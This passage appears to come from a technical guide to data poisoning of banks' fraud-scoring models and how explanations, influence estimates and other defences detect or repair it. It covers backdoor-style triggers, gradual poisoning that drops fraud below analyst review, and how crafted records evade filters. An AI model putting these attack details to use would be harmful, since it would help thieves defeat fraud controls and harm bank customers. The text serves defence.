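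The artificially high share of fraud may have misled the analysts, who were used to seeing much less of it. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), by some of the same researchers, therefore repeated the study with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. It used the actual fraud rate of 15% among reviewed transactions and let the analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague. The researchers measured the revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would earn. They also added two placebos, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing features that should be irrelevant to fraud, such as the seconds in the transaction time or the last two digits of the IP address. Each row of the table covers 500 transactions.

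| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Frauds caught | Cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 41% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% | 1.6% |

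This time the score saved almost half a minute per decision without making the decisions worse. Adding explanations took back some of that time and brought no measurable benefit. The analysts caught less fraud with explanations, but each row includes only about 75 frauds, and the researchers found no significant difference between any real explanation and the score alone. The analysts nevertheless felt more confident, and were sure of 36% of their decisions with LIME compared with 24% with the score alone. The fixed order of the tests may have affected the results, since TreeSHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos came last, when the analysts had perhaps learned to ignore explanations.

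The irrelevant features are the closest thing in either study to a poisoned model, because a trigger hidden in an optional field would also make something that should not matter appear among the main reasons. The analysts noticed that something was wrong, since they rated the quality of the information much lower than with the real explanations. But they did not escalate more cases. They could only approve, decline or escalate the transaction, and nobody had asked them to judge the model. A bank could, at little cost, give its analysts a way to report explanations that make no sense to them directly to the people who train the model.

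In interviews afterwards, the analysts asked for more context, such as whether the highlighted features matched past decisions. That context might also help them recognise poisoning. An analyst who reads that an optional field lowered the score may not find this suspicious, but she would probably question it if she also read that the field had never lowered a score before.

### Faults that nobody has mentioned

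Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested recognition more directly. They trained image classifiers to rely on a false clue, which is close to planting a trigger. For example, they added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones. They counted a model as faulty if adding the clue to other images made it predict the linked class more than 85% of the time.

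They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for use. Each participant saw feature attributions, another kind of explanation, or only the predictions. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible false clues. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Only one method helped those who had, and only when the clues were visible. That method measures how much a model relies on a concept the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect that concept.

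The researchers also compared explanations from faulty and sound models for images without the clue, the only images a person would have if she didn't know what to look for. The explanations were too similar to reveal the fault reliably. Attributions also sometimes highlighted a clue that the model did not use, which would lead an investigator to look for a trigger that does not exist.

Attributions for payments may be easier to read than heatmaps, because an analyst can see the name of each field, while a blurred background in an image has no label. But a bank with 174 features still has to decide which ones are suspicious, and if the attacker uses the amount as the trigger, the analyst will see nothing odd.

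Explanations may contain information that people miss but a computer could use. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) trained 100 faulty and 100 sound image models for each of three false clues. They used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train a classifier to judge whether an explanation came from a faulty model, then tested it on the remaining 30 of each. With heatmaps of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, often because of differences that people could not see. With lists of the training images that most influenced a prediction, it was right 80% to 89% of the time.

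When the image contained no clue and belonged to a class unrelated to the clue, accuracy with heatmaps fell to 59–69%. Each judgement used a single explanation, so a bank could probably do better by combining thousands of explanations for each model. The harder problem is that the classifier had trained on models with the same fault it had to detect. A bank could produce such examples by poisoning copies of its own model, but it would have to guess what a real attacker would do.

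### Explanations written by language models

Few people can read a chart of attributions easily, so some developers have a language model turn it into a paragraph of text. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether such texts help readers make better decisions, in a study of energy use rather than fraud. A gradient-boosted model predicted a French household's electricity use for each of 60 weeks, mainly from its use in earlier weeks. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of the predictions from their SHAP values and also stood in for human readers.

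In one experiment the researchers corrupted the household's past records, making the figures too low in cold weeks and too high in warm ones. Readers then judged whether each prediction was reliable. They recognised 30% of the predictions from corrupted data as unreliable without the text, but only 15% with it. The texts described the attributions accurately, and a fluent account of why the model had made a prediction apparently made the prediction seem reasonable. For uncorrupted weeks, the share that readers correctly called reliable rose from 95% to 98%, so the text made them more trusting in general.

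In another experiment, some readers received a text that described a different week. This text raised confidence nearly as much as the correct one did, and neither made answers significantly more accurate.

The corrupted weeks resemble insertion more than poisoning, because the researchers changed the history given to the model but not the model itself. Language models are also a doubtful substitute for fraud analysts, and the two in this study are no longer recent. Still, the experiment shows a risk for any bank that adds written summaries to its alerts. In the earlier example, a summary about the inserted €500 payments might describe the €900 transfer as normal for this customer, which is accurate but also what the thief wants the analyst to believe. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the summary.

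### Payments that never reach an analyst

All of this assumes that the analyst sees the right payment. At the retailer that Amarasinghe and colleagues studied, the model gives each transaction a score from 0 to 1,000. The system automatically approves everything below 500 (82.1% of transactions) and rejects everything above 617 (another 3.2%). Analysts mainly see the transactions in between, plus some that the retailer's own rules select.

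A successful attack moves fraud below that band, so in case B no one reads the explanation that would have exposed the trigger. In the gradual attack, analysts see some of the affected payments while the scores are still high enough for review. As the scores fall, these payments stop reaching analysts, and an analyst with a full queue is unlikely to notice their absence.

The bank could count its alerts by type of payment. In the four-cell model, high payments to new payees produce all 100 alerts per 10,000 transactions before the attack and none afterwards. A real model divides payments much more finely, so the drop might affect only a few alerts a week, and it would look the same if that kind of fraud had become less common.

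The bank could also have analysts review a random sample of accepted payments. In the simulated attack on an Italian bank's customers, an attacker with limited knowledge placed at most about 114 crafted transfers among 475,767. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a one in five chance of including any of them. An analyst who opened one would see a transfer that matched the customer's habits, because the attacker designed it to. She would be more likely to discover the fraud by phoning the customer than by reading the explanation.

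## Finding and removing the poisoned records

Once a bank concludes that someone has poisoned its model, it has to find the training records responsible, correct or delete them, and retrain the model. A feature attribution identifies an input rather than a record, but sometimes the input is enough to find the records. In the earlier trigger example, if the attributions point to the optional field, the bank can search large payments to new payees for the field's unusual value and find exactly the insider's 20 crafted records.

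Attributions help much less when the crafted records have no such mark. After 100 crafted records were added to the 60 frauds and 40 genuine payments in the "both" cell, its score was 0.30. The attributions show that the payee and the amount affected the score, but all 200 records have a new payee and a high amount. The bank needs a way to trace a score back to particular records.

### The influence of a single record

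An influence estimate predicts how a score would change if the bank removed one training record. Retraining without each record in turn would give the exact answer, but that means 10,100 rounds of training even for the four-cell model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics that needs only the finished model. For a transaction x and one of n training records z,

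change in score(x) ≈ (1/n) · ∇score(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

L(z) is the loss, a measure of the model's error on the record, and ∇L(z) describes how that loss changes as the model's parameters change. H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the records, measures how sharply that average curves, which limits how far a single record can shift the parameters. ∇score(x) converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the score.

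In the four-cell model, the formula reduces to the score minus the record's label, divided by the number of records in the cell. For a crafted record this is (0.30 − 0)/200 = 0.0015. Retraining without the record raises the score by about the same amount, from 0.30 to 60/199, or about 0.3015.

Influence estimates can find records that a list of important features would miss. Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital, after removing all but four of the young children from the data. Three of those four had returned, and the model misjudged many other children. The cause was not obvious from the model's parameters, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when the researchers computed each patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children were each 30 to 40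 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

### Crafted and genuine records with the same influence

The four children stood out because hardly anyone else in the data resembled them. In the "both" cell, the 40 genuine payments have the same features and label as the crafted ones, so they also have the same influence, 0.0015 each. The most influential records are the 60 real frauds. Removing one of them would lower the score by 0.70/200 = 0.0035, so a bank that deleted the most influential records first would start with its evidence of fraud.

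Removing any 100 of the 140 legitimate records would bring the score back to 0.60, since the model treats them identically. But the bank doesn't know how many to remove. Removing all 140 would raise the score to 60/60 = 1. If the 100 extra payments were genuine furniture purchases, the bank should remove none.

Data Shapley, a method that applies the Shapley value to training records instead of features, runs into the same problem. If v(S) is the score from a model trained only on the records in S, the value of record z is

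φ(z) = (1/n) · Σ [v(S with z) − v(S)] / (n − 1 choose |S|)

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out z. Suppose the 60 frauds stay in place and the 140 legitimate records are the players. Together they lower the score from 1 to 0.30, and by the symmetry axiom each receives −0.70/140 = −0.005, whether it is crafted or genuine. The calculation is also far too long to do exactly for a real dataset, so researchers approximate it by training many models on random parts of the data.

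### Groups of records

Influence estimates are least reliable for large groups, because they assume that the model changes very little. Adding up the estimates for the 100 crafted records predicts a score of 0.30 + 100 × 0.0015 = 0.45, but the actual score after removing them is 0.60. With a review threshold of 0.50, the bank would wrongly conclude from the estimate that the repair was not enough. Koh and Liang left the effect of whole groups as an open question. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) proposed a more detailed approximation that, for linear models, came closer to the true effect of removing groups.

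Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found the same tendency to underestimate when they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training records from image, text and audio models. Their correction accounts for how each removed record also stops constraining the parameters, and it was much more accurate in their tests, including one with a deliberately mislabelled image. It would hardly help here, because each record is one of 200 in its cell, and the predicted score would rise from 0.450 to 0.451. The correction matters most for models with many parameters and few records. A bank with a short list of suspect records would do better to retrain without them.

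### Influence in boosted trees

Koh and Liang's formula needs a loss that changes smoothly with the parameters, which is not true of the questions in a decision tree. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) solved this by keeping every question fixed and estimating only how the numbers in the leaves would change. Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, introduced a much faster version, BoostIn. It estimates how far a training record i reduced the loss on a transaction e:

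influence(i, e) = Σ η · ℓ′(e) · (gᵢ + hᵢθ) / (Σⱼ hⱼ + λ)

The outer sum includes only trees in which i and e land in the same leaf. θ is that leaf's value, gᵢ and hᵢ are the first and second derivatives of the loss on record i, and ℓ′(e) is the slope of the loss on e. The sum in the denominator runs over all records j in the leaf, so a record in a crowded leaf has little influence. η limits each tree's contribution, and the constant λ keeps leaf values small.

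Brophy and colleagues compared eight methods on 22 datasets. BoostIn was more than 10,000 times as fast as the earlier method and usually at least as accurate. Retraining without each record in turn, supposedly the gold standard, always found the most influential record but chose groups poorly. Removing its top two records changed the loss less, on average, than removing only the first, because deleting one record can rearrange the trees and change the influence of the other records.

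They also flipped 40% of the training labels at random and counted how many of the flipped labels a person would find by checking records in the order each method ranked them. BoostIn did only slightly better than checking the records with the largest errors first, so a bank could try that simpler method. In the poisoned four-cell model, the 105 real frauds have the largest errors, but among records labelled legitimate, the 140 in the "both" cell come first. An analyst would have to check 140 records instead of 9,995, and 100 of them would be crafted.

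### Tests on poisoned data

Recent methods still tend to assume that poisoned records are unusually influential. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), a defence for models that summarise text, ranks training records by their average influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checks the content of the highest-ranked ones. The content check is essential because genuine records can be just as influential.

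*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a method that does not need training data. It checks whether any record in a trusted set helps to explain a new prediction, and flags the prediction as suspicious if none does. This could help a bank that bought its model, if the supplier discloses the parameters. A payment with a rare trigger might stand out, but one affected by gradual poisoning would probably resemble many trusted payments.

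In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) started from one image that a poisoned classifier was known to have misjudged and computed the influence of every training image on it. They then gave the image a random label, blurred, rotated or recoloured it, and recomputed the influences. The influence of poisoned images fell consistently, while that of clean images showed no clear pattern. They had poisoned between 0.25% and 1% of the 50,000 training images. Standard influence estimates found few of the poisoned images, and the new method led to the best repairs in all their tests. A bank could make similar small changes to a payment, but in the four-cell model the influence of crafted and genuine records would still change identically.

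An outside fraudster's records are also hard to find, because the bank accepted them at low scores and the model usually fits them well. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, showed that common influence estimators overlook such records. They hid 150 handwritten zeros, labelled as aeroplanes, among 10,000 photographs, then tried to identify which training images had influenced the classification of another zero. The standard methods consistently failed to rank the 150 zeros highly. Correcting the methods so that they no longer penalised records with small errors improved one measure of ranking quality by up to 25 times.

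In tests on images, text and speech, their corrected method often found every malicious record without flagging any clean ones. They also used it to find the attack's target, by looking for cases that depend on an unusual number of very influential records. The method may work less well on fraud data, where about 99% of records or more belong to one class. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that this method and another tracing method did worse when the training data were unbalanced. Attackers may also adapt, and *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) observes that researchers rarely consider participants who deliberately manipulate influence scores.

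### Who made the payments

No method that reads only features and labels can separate two records that are identical in both. But the bank also knows the sender, recipient and device for each payment. Suppose the 40 genuine payments came from 40 unconnected customers, and the 100 crafted ones came from four accounts that share a phone. Removing one genuine customer's payment moves the score by 0.0015, whereas removing all 100 payments from the linked accounts moves it by 0.30. The bank could therefore group its records by linked accounts and retrain the model without each suspicious group.

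This would also turn up innocent groups. A builder may pay many new suppliers in a month, and a family may share a tablet. A popular furniture shop may receive money from hundreds of new customers, but they have no connection to each other. If the payments come from 30 hijacked accounts, the account holders are also unconnected, so the bank has to check where the money went and whether the same device controlled several of the accounts.

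Later fraud reports are often the best lead. When one victim reports a theft, the bank can search for other payments to the same payee or from the same device. Even a fraudster who poisons the model through his own accounts must eventually steal from someone. Once that theft is reported, the bank can compute which training records most lowered the stolen payment's score and check whether any of them are linked to the thief.

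When the attacker is an insider, the evidence is in the bank's own systems. Cinà and colleagues recommend allowing only trusted staff to change training data and keeping an audit trail of who changed what. If one employee entered all 100 poisoned records on the same afternoon, the bank could use the audit trail to find them without influence estimates.

### Deleting some of the records

Removing only some of the poisoned records may not be enough. If the bank deletes half of the 100 crafted records, the cell's score rises to 60/150 = 0.40, which is still too low for review. It has to delete at least 80 to reach 0.50. A trigger can still work if the bank misses just one of the insider's 20 records. If the model allows very small leaves, that one record gives payments with the unusual value a score of 0/1 = 0.

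Goel and colleagues (2024), cited by Li and colleagues, found that retraining without a random half of the poisoned images failed to remove even a simple trigger, whereas retraining without any of them succeeded. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, therefore developed a way to weaken a trigger inside a trained model when only some of the poisoned records are known. It reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

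Machine unlearning removes the effect of records from a trained model without full retraining. *MUBox* (2025) tested it on image classifiers and found that its success depends on the attack, even when the defender knows every poisoned record. Banks need unlearning less, because they already retrain their tree models regularly and can leave out the suspect records next time.

The bank must also decide whether to delete a record or correct it. If the 100 payments were thefts, labelling them as fraud gives the cell a score of 160/200 = 0.80. If they were transfers between the fraudster's own accounts, labelling them as fraud would train the model on thefts that never happened. Deleting them is then more accurate and restores the score to 0.60.

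### Defences that do not depend on explanations

Other defences can limit the damage before anyone identifies a poisoned record. Cinà and colleagues note that most defences work against only one kind of attack, and in fraud scoring each has a different weakness.

| Defence | Most useful against | Does little against |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering unusual records | Careless edits to the training data | Payments that imitate a customer's habits |
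| Training with a proven bound | Small numbers of crafted records | Larger attacks, or a dishonest trainer |
| Independently checked labels | Thefts stored as legitimate | Payments between a fraudster's own accounts |
| Delayed use of new labels | Thefts that victims report | Insiders, and fraudsters' own accounts |
| Return to an earlier model | Any poisoning that began after that model | Older poisoning, and insertion |

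**Filtering** takes little compute and needs no trusted data, but it assumes that poisoned records look unusual. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that carefully designed attacks can get past common filters. By poisoning 3% of the data, they raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24%. Older attacks that ignored the filters failed, so filtering is still worthwhile against a careless attacker. These tests assumed an attacker who knew the training data and wanted to cause as many errors as possible. With limited knowledge, the simulated bank fraudster placed less than a hundredth of the share of records that this attacker could add.

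Filters also remove rare but genuine payments. The "both" cell contains 140 records labelled legitimate, or 1.4% of all legitimate records. A filter that discarded the rarest 5% would remove all of them, including the 40 genuine ones, and the cell's score would become 1. At the refusal threshold of 0.9 from the first example, the bank would then refuse genuine payments that it used to hold for review.

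**Proven bounds** guarantee that a prediction stays the same if an attacker changes no more than a certain number of training records. According to *UTrace* (2024), most such methods train many models. In a simple version, the bank splits its records into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the majority vote. Each crafted record can then change at most one vote. If 80 of 101 models classify a payment as fraud, an attacker needs at least 30 crafted records to reverse the decision.

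This guarantee is hard to provide when fraud is rare. To withstand the roughly 114 crafted transfers that the simulated attacker placed with limited knowledge, the Italian bank would need at least 229 models that all agree. Each model would learn from about 21 frauds, fewer than three of them real. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that defences with guarantees can make up to ten times as many errors on clean data. Less strict methods limit how far each record can move the model during training, but this also makes it harder for the model to learn a new kind of fraud from its first few victims.

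A bank can get **independently checked labels** by asking customers whether they made a payment, instead of assuming they did when nobody complains. This takes staff time, and how much depends on which records the bank checks. If the 100 crafted records were thefts, five calls about randomly chosen legitimate records would have a 5% chance of reaching a victim, compared with 99.8% for five calls about legitimate records in the "both" cell. An alarm that points to the right group of payments is therefore useful even if it cannot identify the individual records. Calling does not help if the fraudster owns the account, because he will confirm the payment.

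**Delaying new labels** gives victims time to complain before the bank trains the model on their payments. If the 100 crafted payments were thefts and 40 victims reported them in time, the cell's score would be 100/200 = 0.50, just enough for review. A two-week delay would be long enough for most card thefts but not for investment scams, and the model would learn nothing about new customer habits during that time. The bank could use confirmed frauds at once and hold back only the payments it has labelled legitimate by default, but the model would then tend to score new kinds of genuine payment too high.

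**Returning to an earlier model** is the fastest repair because the bank doesn't have to identify the crafted records, though it does need to know when the attack began. In the earlier example of slow poisoning, the alarm came at about the fifth retraining, so the last clean model would be five versions old. That is five weeks with weekly retraining but more than a year with quarterly retraining. An old model misses recent kinds of fraud, and the bank would also have to keep the data and software it needs.

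Stored versions of the model can help the bank date the attack. If the bank scores the same large payment to a new payee with each version, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.55, then to 0.50, and continues to fall. The first drop shows which batch of new records to search, although ordinary drift can make the starting point harder to identify. Unless the bank finds and removes the poisoned records, the next retraining will bring the poisoning back.
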